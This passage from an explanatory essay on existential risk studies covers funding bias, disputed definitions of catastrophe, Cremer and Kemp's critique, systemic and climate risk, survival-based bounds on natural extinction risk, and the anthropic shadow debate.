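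Defenders can also point out that donor-funded institutes have employed some of the field's harshest critics, including Kemp and Cremer. The review by Jehn and colleagues cites several papers that call AI risk overstated, including one by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. The review is also critical of the field, and its data and code are public, so anyone can check the counts.

### Data that could settle the question

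Agreement between donors and the people they fund is weak evidence that donors steer the research. If AI is the largest risk, wise donors and honest researchers will both say so, but a biased funding system could produce the same agreement even if it isn't.

Medical researchers have made progress on a similar problem by comparing many studies of similar treatments. A 2017 review by the Cochrane network found that studies with company funding were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies without it. Nobody can copy this method exactly for existential risk, because so few independent teams estimate the same quantity. But funders already have other useful data:

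- Rejected applications, with names removed and reviewers' scores attached. If sceptical proposals won funding as often as others with the same scores for quality, selection would look fair.
- The results of a lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation sometimes draws lots between proposals that its reviewers cannot separate. A donor could do the same and later compare what the winners and losers studied and concluded.
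- The FTX grants. Some recipients had received their money before the collapse and others had not. If those who lost out moved towards the surviving donors' favourite topics more often than the rest, money was probably the reason.

None of these would be perfect. The FTX Future Fund made only a few hundred grants, and recipients who got their money early may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later work. Reviewers who share a donor's views might also give sceptical proposals low scores for quality.

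To show sound judgement, donors would also need a record of predictions. Berger told Smith that recent events resemble what his colleagues predicted years ago, and that the early bets on AI have turned out well. He may be right, but he chose the examples afterwards. A dated list of what Coefficient's staff expected when they made each grant, including the predictions that failed, would be much stronger evidence.

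## Do researchers agree on what they are studying?

Researchers agree that human extinction, the clearest case, would be an existential catastrophe, but they disagree about much of what else would count. Without knowing which events count, nobody can score a forecast of "existential catastrophe". Sundaram and Mani reviewed the definitions for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, and found that none is settled. Researchers also disagree about whether to study dangers such as asteroids and pandemics separately, or to study how societies break down under any of them.

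### Lost potential and lost lives

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions depend on the loss of humanity's "potential", so anyone who applies them needs some idea of what humanity ought to become. In 2013, Bostrom said it should reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity could fail by dying out first, by collapsing or stagnating permanently, by reaching maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or by reaching it and then ruining its prospects.

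Researchers can apply a definition based on deaths without deciding what future humanity should have, such as whether it should settle other planets. These definitions do include the moral judgement that mass death is terrible, but almost everyone shares it.

The two kinds of definition give opposite answers in cases like these:

| Outcome | Permanent loss of potential (Bostrom, 2013) | Death of at least 10% of people |
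|---|---|---|
| People live sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but technology barely advances | Counts | Does not count |
| A plague kills a third of humanity, and the survivors rebuild | Does not count | Counts |

The example of stagnation comes from *Democratising Risk* by Cremer and Kemp (2024), who doubt that many people would think such a future as bad as extinction in a nuclear war. Ord leaves "potential" open, so his definition isn't tied to technological maturity. But he too warns of "desired dystopias", such as a world that has chosen to give up all further technological progress.

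Anyone who counts deaths still has to choose a threshold. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested in 2008 that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would be a global catastrophe. The popular threshold of 10% of the world's population comes from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. In 2022 Kemp and several colleagues proposed 25%, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, to separate unprecedented disasters from ones like the Black Death. With today's population, 10% is about 800 million deaths and 25% is about 2 billion. COVID-19 killed 7 million people by official counts and perhaps 20 million in reality, so it may have passed the lowest threshold but was far below the others.

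Sundaram and Mani leave the word "potential" out of their working definition, which covers extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. Their definition is easier to apply, though people could still disagree about what counts as a collapse. It is also unsettled how quickly a disaster must unfold. A widely used definition of catastrophic biological risks requires the disaster to be "sudden", but researchers at Cambridge have asked whether a slow, chronic disease that spreads from person to person might qualify.

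These differences confuse outsiders. Cremer and Kemp complain that journalists keep reporting Ord's overall estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although his figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

### Cremer and Kemp's case against the techno-utopian approach

In the first version of their paper, released in 2021, Cremer and Kemp called existing ways of studying existential risk "not yet fit for purpose" and suggested that these methods might even increase the danger.

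Cremer and Kemp criticise a cluster of ideas that they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people may be obliged to choose whatever they expect to be best for the far future. According to this approach, a technologically mature civilisation could contain vast numbers of happy beings, so failing to create one would be an existential catastrophe that people have an overwhelming duty to prevent. Cremer and Kemp find this reasoning in Bostrom's papers and, to varying degrees, in most of the field's best-known books. They acknowledge that not every publication that draws on the approach explicitly supports all of it.

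Cremer and Kemp also argue that very few people hold this combination of views. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, people who judge acts by their results, and total utilitarians are only a fraction of those. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This evidence is thin, because a survey of an association's members cannot measure how many outsiders share their beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how the wider public would answer. They also accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to letting a small group, concentrated in a few elite universities and supported by very rich donors, set priorities for humanity based on such a view.

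Cremer and Kemp argue that leaving "potential" undefined does not solve the problem. Ord proposes that humanity should first reduce existential risks to a low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot know whether their potential is safe until they have decided what it is. Ord also treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not. Bostrom at least states his transhumanist values openly, which makes them easier to reject. None of the definitions specifies how much potential humanity must lose, or how certain the loss must be, so two careful analysts could classify the same risk differently.

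Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that politicians could misuse these ideas. Bostrom has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. Someone who took this literally could justify almost any emergency measure. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom considered inventions that would destroy civilisation by default, and concluded that preventing this might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. In one version, people wear tags with cameras and microphones, which officials monitor with the help of AI. Cremer and Kemp worry that an aspiring autocrat would find this argument useful, though they do not accuse Bostrom of wanting a police state. He presented the surveillance as what such an invention would require.

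Their evidence for this danger is mostly historical. During the Cold War, the threat of nuclear attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons, and to surround those weapons with unprecedented secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This correlation doesn't show that the powers caused the deaths, since governments may use them more when a disaster is going badly in ways the study did not measure.

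The obvious alternative to surveillance is to stop developing the most dangerous technologies. Cremer and Kemp say this option looks impossible and undesirable under the techno-utopian approach, which counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe. They find more hope in history. After the United States tried to extend the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification, and research on it seems to have declined.

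They propose four remedies:

- Study the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and from the question of what a good society looks like.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind every risk analysis.
- Adopt better methods from climate science and disaster research.
- Bring in researchers with different values, and let citizens' assemblies judge the field's policy recommendations.

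### Can researchers leave ethics out?

The problem with the first remedy is that nobody can choose priorities without making an ethical judgement. Suppose one programme lowers by 1 in 1,000 the chance of a war that would kill 2 billion people but allow the survivors to recover, and another lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000.

- War programme: 0.001 × 2 billion = 2 million lives
- Extinction programme: 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives

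The war programme is better for people now alive, but someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will probably choose the other one. People who agree on all the facts could therefore still disagree about which programme to fund.

Cremer and Kemp accept this, calling the field "inseparable from a moral inquiry" and saying that some questions will always combine facts with values. Their remedy is therefore limited. Researchers can estimate the chance of extinction without agreeing on how bad it would be, and then debate values openly. This seems workable for extinction but harder for dystopias, because nobody can estimate the chance of a dystopia without first deciding what counts as one.

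Another reply is that the case for prevention does not depend on techno-utopian beliefs, because catastrophes also threaten people now alive. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories condemn extinction, but deny that all of these theories support giving overwhelming weight to the far future. The remaining dispute is mainly about how existential risks compare with other problems, and about outcomes that kill nobody, such as stagnation.

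Their charge that the field dismisses bans and moratoriums was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Since then, major donors to existential risk research have paid for campaigns to restrict or halt advanced AI. Evidently, people can worry about extinction without believing that technology is unstoppable.

Democratic control also has limits. Cremer and Kemp cite models in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals, and they argue that voters will not tolerate a serious risk of their own deaths. But this self-interest does little for people not yet born. Voters can also be cautious about the wrong things. If a citizens' assembly rejected nuclear power as too dangerous and its country burned more coal instead, the decision could increase the total risk. Assemblies would be a useful check on extreme proposals, such as universal surveillance, but not a reliable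 way to rank risks.

### From single hazards to whole systems

It is possible to keep Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid and still reject the way much of the field has studied them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, take roughly this position. They object that researchers have concentrated on single, spectacular events that could kill everyone directly, when slower combinations of ordinary failures might be just as deadly and more likely. These are the Copenhagen scholars who separate a hazard from vulnerability and exposure, and they express the idea as a formula:

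risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

If the hazard is a new virus, public distrust of health officials is a vulnerability, and crowded cities and air travel increase exposure. Some vulnerabilities come with being human or living on one planet. Others result from neglect or bad policy, and people create some deliberately, as they did with nuclear arsenals.

If exposure stays fixed, an example needs only two numbers. Suppose a hazard has a 1% chance of occurring and collapse follows in 10% of cases:

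- Original risk: 1% × 10% = 0.1%
- With the hazard halved: 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%
- With vulnerability halved: 1% × 5% = 0.05%

Either change cuts the risk by the same amount, so a funder should prefer the cheaper one. The case for reducing a vulnerability is stronger when many hazards share it. If the world faced ten independent hazards like this one, the total risk would be about 1%. Halving one hazard would remove 0.05 percentage points, whereas halving a weakness common to all ten would remove about 0.5. Food reserves might reduce such a shared weakness, since they would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact.

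This reasoning fails for a hazard that would overwhelm any defence. If an asteroid were large enough to kill everyone whatever they had stored, only deflecting it would help. People who fear a hostile superintelligence see it similarly, because it could look for ways around human defences. Part of the disagreement between hazard-based and systemic researchers is therefore about the factual question of how many of the worst hazards resilience could help against.

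In 2018, Shahar Avin and five co-authors proposed another way to break down a catastrophe, by asking which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. Sundaram and Mani explain that in the case of a large asteroid, the food system fails, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and people have no way to deflect the asteroid. The food system also fails in scenarios with quite different causes, which makes it an obvious place to build resilience.

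The approach can also change which hazards look dangerous. Ord's discussion of volcanoes concentrates on super-eruptions, but Mani and two colleagues argued in 2021 that a much smaller eruption could do global damage if it struck a "pinch point", where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital systems lie close together.

People's responses also matter. When food prices rise sharply, countries often restrict exports, which usually pushes world prices higher. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. This might look safe by itself, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly. Liu and colleagues point out that AI creates similar trade-offs. Better surveillance could catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government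 or reveal where a rival hides its nuclear weapons.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), by Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues, brings much of this work together and adds the idea of amplification, in which a shock grows as it passes through connected systems. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and caused billions of dollars in lost trade. Trade and travel links help places cope with small shocks, because supplies can come from elsewhere, but they also let large failures spread. The paper borrows the image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. The paper also describes latent risk, which exists today but matters only in certain future conditions, especially after another catastrophe.

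The paper says its framework is not a complete causal model. It can help people find weaknesses they had overlooked, but it does not predict how often a blocked canal or failed harvest would lead to collapse. A funder could reasonably use it to find projects that would help in many disasters, but would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on each.

### Climate change as a contributor

Climate change shows how much the choice of approach can matter. Heat alone is unlikely to wipe out humanity. Heat stress would threaten survival in certain regions after about 7 °C of warming, and for most of the world's population only after about 11 °C. Reaching such temperatures would take very high emissions far into the future, or much stronger natural feedbacks than scientists expect. Researchers who look for a direct cause of extinction therefore tend to rank climate change low.

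Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong test, and say a field looking for one hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They would ask how much warming raises the overall chance of extinction, including through war, famine and disease. The answer could be very different. Suppose, using invented figures, that warming has a 0.05% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, and all other hazards together have a 5% chance. If warming made each of the others a tenth more likely, it would add 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, ten times its direct contribution.

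The mechanisms are plausible. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes how rising seas, crop failures and extreme heat could make regions uninhabitable and displace huge numbers of people. Other researchers describe a possible "death spiral", in which damaged ecosystems reduce harvests, hunger leads to conflict, and governments at war neglect the land, which deteriorates further.

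Nobody has shown that the real multiplier is close to a tenth. Sceptics note that crop yields have risen greatly while the planet has warmed, and that gains from better farming may well exceed projected losses of up to about 20% for major crops at 5 °C. People worried about the death spiral reply that average yields are a poor guide to sudden shocks, such as several large harvests failing in the same year. A 2017 survey of the evidence found that climate seemed to affect small-scale violence more than international war. That weakens the case for a link between climate change and nuclear war, which is probably the most important route to extinction. As of 2021, researchers had apparently never assessed this link rigorously.

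The systemic approach also makes rankings harder to interpret. A death in a climate-driven nuclear war counts toward both climate change and nuclear weapons, so the risks' shares of the total can add up to more than 100%. A funder cannot simply divide a budget in proportion to those shares.

### The "Seven Questions" and what has changed

Lalitha Sundaram, Matthijs Maas and SJ Beard set out the field's unresolved problems in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022). In simplified form, they asked:

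1. How should researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why should extreme technological risks come before other global problems, and what harm might the field do?
3. What approaches to studying and managing the risks are possible?
4. How can the field become a coherent science?
5. How should it try to influence the world?
6. How diverse is the field, and how would greater diversity help?
7. How can researchers best reflect on these questions and communicate about them?

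They explained why people might answer differently but gave no definitive answers. *From Evaluation to Action*, a 2024 book chapter by Sundaram, Maas and Beard, again includes a section of seven questions.

Work on the third question has probably changed the most. Researchers now have several frameworks for studying how risks interact, and the systemic wave that Beard and Torres described has continued to grow. But everyday practice has changed less. According to *Global systemic risk*, by Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, researchers still typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately.

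Researchers also know more about their own field. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) imagined the field's future as a way to discuss what it should achieve and how to tell whether it was making progress. Jehn and colleagues then counted the field's papers and authors in detail and confirmed that it lacks diversity. A group of researchers had already acknowledged this in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which they wrote after a workshop run by the Oxford and Cambridge institutes in May 2023. A newer think tank, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, studies the risks from a Latin American perspective.

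Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that talk of extinction from AI does not distract the public from present harms, which partly answers the second question. Progress on the fourth is slower because researchers still lack agreed definitions. Sundaram and Mani's review for the UN at least shows that researchers can work with international bodies without first agreeing on humanity's potential.

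Priorities are far from settled, even for a single technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The 272 participants assessed how severe various AI risks were, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for dealing with them, but not whether the available remedies would work or what they would cost. The paper acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer to tackle a moderate risk that is easy to fix before a severe one that nobody knows how to reduce, and suggests a separate Delphi study of possible remedies.

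## What can humanity's survival so far tell us about the risk of extinction?

*Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and disease, which puts a useful upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural hazards. This record offers almost no reassurance about nuclear weapons or AI, because people have lived with them for such a short time. Some researchers have argued that survival is misleading evidence even about natural hazards, since nobody would be left to observe an extinction.

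### A limit on natural risk

Suppose humanity faces the same small chance of natural extinction, r, every year. The chance of surviving N years is then about exp(−rN). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this formula to find risks that fit badly with 200,000 years of survival:

- Yearly risk of 1 in 87,000: exp(−200,000 ÷ 87,000) = exp(−2.3) ≈ 10%
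- Yearly risk of 1 in 14,000: exp(−200,000 ÷ 14,000) = exp(−14.3) ≈ 0.00006%

If the yearly risk of extinction were above 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had less than a 10% chance of lasting this long. If it were above 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Over a century, the first limit is about 0.1% (100 ÷ 87,000), roughly a hundredth of Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI, although his estimate is a personal judgement. The limit also covers natural hazards that nobody has discovered yet.

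The chance that the true risk lies above the limit also depends on what someone believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 10%. Someone who starts out thinking a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is ten times more likely than a risk of 1 in a million should still slightly favour the higher figure after learning that humanity has survived for 200,000 years. The stricter test can overturn much stronger prior beliefs. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 should end up with odds of more than 1,000 to 1 against it.

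A longer record gives a tighter limit, so the result depends on when humanity's record begins:

| Starting point | Years of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
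| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row assumes that earlier human species faced much the same dangers as we do. But several of those species died out, possibly partly because of our ancestors, so the first row is safer to use.

Other evidence suggests that the true risk is well below even the 1 in 87,000 limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the highest estimate of the usual extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions a year for every million species, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, even counting the smaller ones.

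Large volcanic eruptions are the hardest case to reconcile with the limit. By one estimate, eruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years on average. If so, people have lived through about a dozen, so such eruptions cannot usually cause human extinction. The largest in the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

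The limit applies only to extinction. Scattered groups of hunter-gatherers could survive an eruption that would ruin a civilisation dependent on farming and trade. Agriculture is about 10,000 years old. Over that period, the same 10% test allows a natural risk of collapse of about 2.3% a century, some 20 times the limit for extinction. Even that limit assumes early villages were as fragile as modern cities. So the survival record doesn't contradict the estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an eruption this century large enough to threaten civilisation.

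### Eighty-one years with nuclear weapons

No nuclear war has wiped out humanity since 1945. When an event has never happened, statisticians often look for the highest rate that would still give such a record 5% of the time:

exp(−81r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3.0 ÷ 81 ≈ 3.7% a year

At 95% confidence, the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is below about 3.7%. That limit is not reassuring, since a risk of 3.7% a year would make extinction more than 97% likely within a century. For any hazard, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of years humanity has survived it. Humanity would have to survive about 3,000 years with nuclear weapons to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000 a year. For a technology that is ten years old, the limit is above 25% a year.

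The calculation also assumes that the risk has stayed constant. In 1945 the United States had far too few nuclear bombs to kill everyone, so the relevant record is shorter than 81 years. A new weapon or a new arms race could make most of that record irrelevant.

None of this means that the nuclear risk is anywhere near 3.7%. It means that anyone who thinks the risk is much lower needs other evidence, such as what is known about the effects of nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to show that human-made risks probably exceed natural ones by using President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least:

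1/3 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 3,000

This is more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit on natural risk. But 1962 was an exceptionally dangerous year. If it accounted for all the nuclear risk since 1945, the average would be about 1 in 243,000 a year, well below the 1 in 87,000 limit. The figure of one war in 1,000 is also an assumption. The comparison makes it plausible that human-made risks are larger, but the survival record alone can't show that they are.

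Many hazards are partly natural and partly human-made. A new virus may come from animals but spread by air travel. Someone might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Jehn and colleagues cite Baum (2023), who challenges the idea of a "natural" global catastrophe.

The limit is still somewhat useful in these cases. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times more dangerous than in the past. That is possible, but it needs an argument. Modern conditions can also reduce risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that people now live in so many environments that a disaster would have to reach nearly all of them to cause extinction.

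We can learn more from a short record by studying near misses. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a proposal by Gordon Woo to study what could easily have happened as well as what did. A year with several false alarms and no nuclear war is less reassuring than a quiet one, although both count the same in a simple tally of years without war. It is difficult to decide how close each alarm came to war, and doing so takes a model or an expert's judgement.

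### The anthropic shadow

People can only find a past that allowed them to exist, so nobody alive today could discover that humanity died out in 1500. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Over some long period, each has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and the inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption. Of the 500 that do, only 50 still have inhabitants afterwards. Geologists on the 550 inhabited planets would therefore find an eruption on only 50 of them, or 9%, although the true chance was 50%.

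This example comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, their name for the part of history that no survivor could observe. If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance that observers survive it, survivors will find it in their past with probability:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 9%

The true probability is 5.5 times higher than survivors would estimate from their history. For a rare event, they understate the probability by a factor of roughly 1/Q, where Q is the chance that humanity survives the event. That factor is almost 10 if the event kills everyone nine times in ten, but only about 1.1 if it does so one time in ten. If the event always kills everyone, survivors find no trace of it however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people can then learn nothing about the risk from history alone.

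Ćirković had used the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to discuss the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Only a fairly narrow range of impacts at that moment could have led to modern humans, because one that was too small might have left the dinosaurs dominant and one that was too large could have killed off the mammals as well.

Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by looking at other galaxies, and surveys of nearby asteroids now matter more than counts of craters on Earth. Estimates of supervolcano risk are among the most exposed to the supposed bias, because geologists must rely on Earth's own rocks.

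### Attempts to correct for the shadow

Physicists faced a version of this problem when they assessed the safety of particle accelerators. Some people feared that a collision might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had produced more violent collisions for billions of years without harming the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues objected that surviving observers would see the same record no matter how often such disasters happened elsewhere.

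Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoided the objection by using the Earth's age. If disasters that sterilise planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster could strike. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculated that the average interval between such disasters is more than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

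They then used a safety report's estimate that the relevant collisions occur in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators. This puts the yearly risk from accelerators below about 1 in a trillion. The method cannot offer similar reassurance about engineered viruses, because nature has not been producing them for billions of years.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same bias might undermine their own limit. Perhaps a species needs a very long time to develop language, writing and science. Any species able to study its past would then find a long one, even if most such species die young. They modelled this in four ways:

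1. The ability to study the past arises by chance, with the same probability each year.
2. It arises by chance, but becomes more likely over time.
3. It requires several chance steps in a row.
4. It always takes a fixed amount of time.

In the first model, the bias can never be large. Even if science is extraordinarily unlikely to arise in any given year, the 1 in 87,000 limit loosens only to about 1 in 51,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000. This is because a species at high risk of extinction has to develop science quickly if it is to develop it at all. If extinction usually comes within 1,000 years and science usually takes a million, the few species that develop science will typically have done so after about 1,000 years, so their past would be much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

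The bias can be severe in the fourth model. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every species that studied its past would find at least that much history, and we could learn nothing about the risk of extinction from the length of our own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because chance affects almost every biological and cultural process. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

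The second and third models come close to the fourth only with extreme assumptions. The third model needs about 16 steps to make a record as long as ours typical when the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000. With that many steps, the chance of science arising within the first 10,000 years is less than one in a trillion, which seems far too low.

### The case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic of the 1,000 planets but denies that survivors should raise their estimate of the risk because of it. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the correction leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Dangerous planets that survive tend to have misleadingly quiet histories, but very few dangerous planets survive.

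The two effects can be compared on two planets with 11 periods of history each. On the safer planet, the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11. On the dangerous one it is 1 in 2. On both, an eruption has a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Suppose the inhabitants find exactly one eruption in their past:

| | Safer planet | Dangerous planet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% |
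| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 10% | 39% |
| Chance of surviving and finding exactly one | 3.9% | 0.054% |

If people find one eruption in their past, the overall odds are about 72 to 1 that they live on the safer planet. The second row alone would lead them to conclude that they probably live on the dangerous one, which is the anthropic shadow, but the first row favours the safer planet by about 280 to 1. Ordinary statistics would give exactly the same overall odds for a harmless event that happened once in 11 periods. The chance of surviving the eruption doesn't affect the odds, because it is 10% on either planet.

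If the true chance of an eruption is 50%, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only about 9% of periods. But someone who finds eruptions in 9% of periods shouldn't necessarily conclude that the true chance is 50%. Thomas compares that inference to the mistake of a doctor who looks only at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow might reply that Earth's inhabitants could never have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian, Jill, who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen it die, so its survival is clearly evidence for her that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only relevant difference between them is who they are, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so Jack can draw the same conclusion.

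Survivorship bias depends on how the sample was chosen. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and asks about their diet will learn little from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence that their diet was healthy. Assuming that humanity resembles the first group because it has survived takes for granted what the argument is supposed to prove.

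Others had reached similar conclusions earlier. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, describes a catastrophe that sometimes turns the sky green. People under a blue sky could make the same argument for raising their estimates of the risk, and it would be just as wrong, even though people could still see a green sky. *Anthropically blind*, a 2023 post, concludes more generally that people should not use special reasoning about their own demise.

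Crisford also imagines someone playing Russian roulette with one of two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000, but the player doesn't know which is which. A player who survives the first shot should keep the same gun for the second, because surviving is evidence that it is the safer one. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about 1 chance in 1,000.

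The shadow can still arise under one unusual assumption. Under some theories, people should reason as if they were a random member of a "reference class", a group of observers who might have been them. Suppose the universe has a vast number of inhabited planets, and the class includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. At least one planet will almost certainly reach that stage, so the existence of such observers is little evidence about the risk. But it is hard to say which moment on another planet is the "same stage" as 2026 on Earth, and the assumption leads to bad decisions about the guns.

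A wider reference class can bring in other effects. Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets and two possible levels of risk in the discussion of *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post that shared Thomas's paper. Survivors should think there is a 38.5% chance that the higher level is correct under one common anthropic theory, and a 35.7% chance under its main rival. Philip Trammell replied that the gap came from the doomsday argument, which infers an early end from people's position in history, and not from the anthropic shadow. Beard and colleagues rated the doomsday argument very low for rigour and report that people have used it to reach very different conclusions, including a 20% chance of extinction within a century.

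Later work also gives little support to the anthropic shadow. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that selection problems are not specific to observers and can arise with any kind of sample. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a new framework, mainly for judging how common life is in the universe. It multiplies the chance that a particular person exists by the chance of picking that person from the reference class. Nobody exists on a planet that has already lost all its life, so survival counts as evidence in the first step. The framework also requires a sufficiently large reference class, which seems to exclude the narrow one that would support the shadow.

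Thomas has the stronger argument. Rose wrote that people in effective altruism had often assumed in conversation that the anthropic shadow was real, and he put the chance that he would end up fully agreeing with Thomas at over 80%. The field did correct the mistake, but it took 14 years after the 2010 paper to do so in a way that persuaded many of the people who had believed it.

### What difference the dispute makes

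Thomas's argument makes both of the main calculations that tried to correct for the anthropic shadow slightly more reassuring. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated the existence of observers as given, but if it counts as evidence, their original limit holds. By the same argument, Tegmark and Bostrom could have used the time since the Big Bang in their calculation.

| Estimate | With a correction for the shadow | Without one |
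|---|---|---|
| Yearly natural extinction risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving 200,000 years | 1 in 51,000 at most | 1 in 87,000 |
| Shortest average interval between disasters that sterilise planets, at 95% confidence | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |

The first figure for sterilising disasters comes from the Earth's late formation, and the second comes from 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay. Neither change should affect funding decisions. The natural extinction risk per century is below about 0.2% with the correction and 0.1% without it, and fossil evidence suggests it is even lower.

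For supervolcanoes, the anthropic shadow would matter only if eruptions usually killed everyone. If people had a 90% chance of surviving one, correcting for the shadow would raise the estimated frequency by about a tenth. Published estimates for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres range from once every 17,000 years to once every 1.1 million, a 65-fold difference. Better dating of volcanic rock would narrow that range far more than any theory of observer selection.

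The same applies to nuclear war, which might kill billions of people and still leave survivors. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, correcting for the shadow would raise an estimate of how often such wars happen by about 0.1%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore evidence about the risk, but 81 years is too short to show that the risk is low.

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 estimates of existential risk and found that most did not correct for the shadow, so few would need revising now. One exception is *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), in which Alexey Turchin accepts the shadow but thinks it would usually shorten the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which leaves millions of years. He worries more that the Earth may be overdue for a natural disaster, such as runaway global warming, that a small human action could trigger. If Thomas is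 right, our survival gives no special reason to think the planet is so fragile, and the chance of runaway warming is a question for climate science.

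## Can models estimate the risk of events with no precedent?

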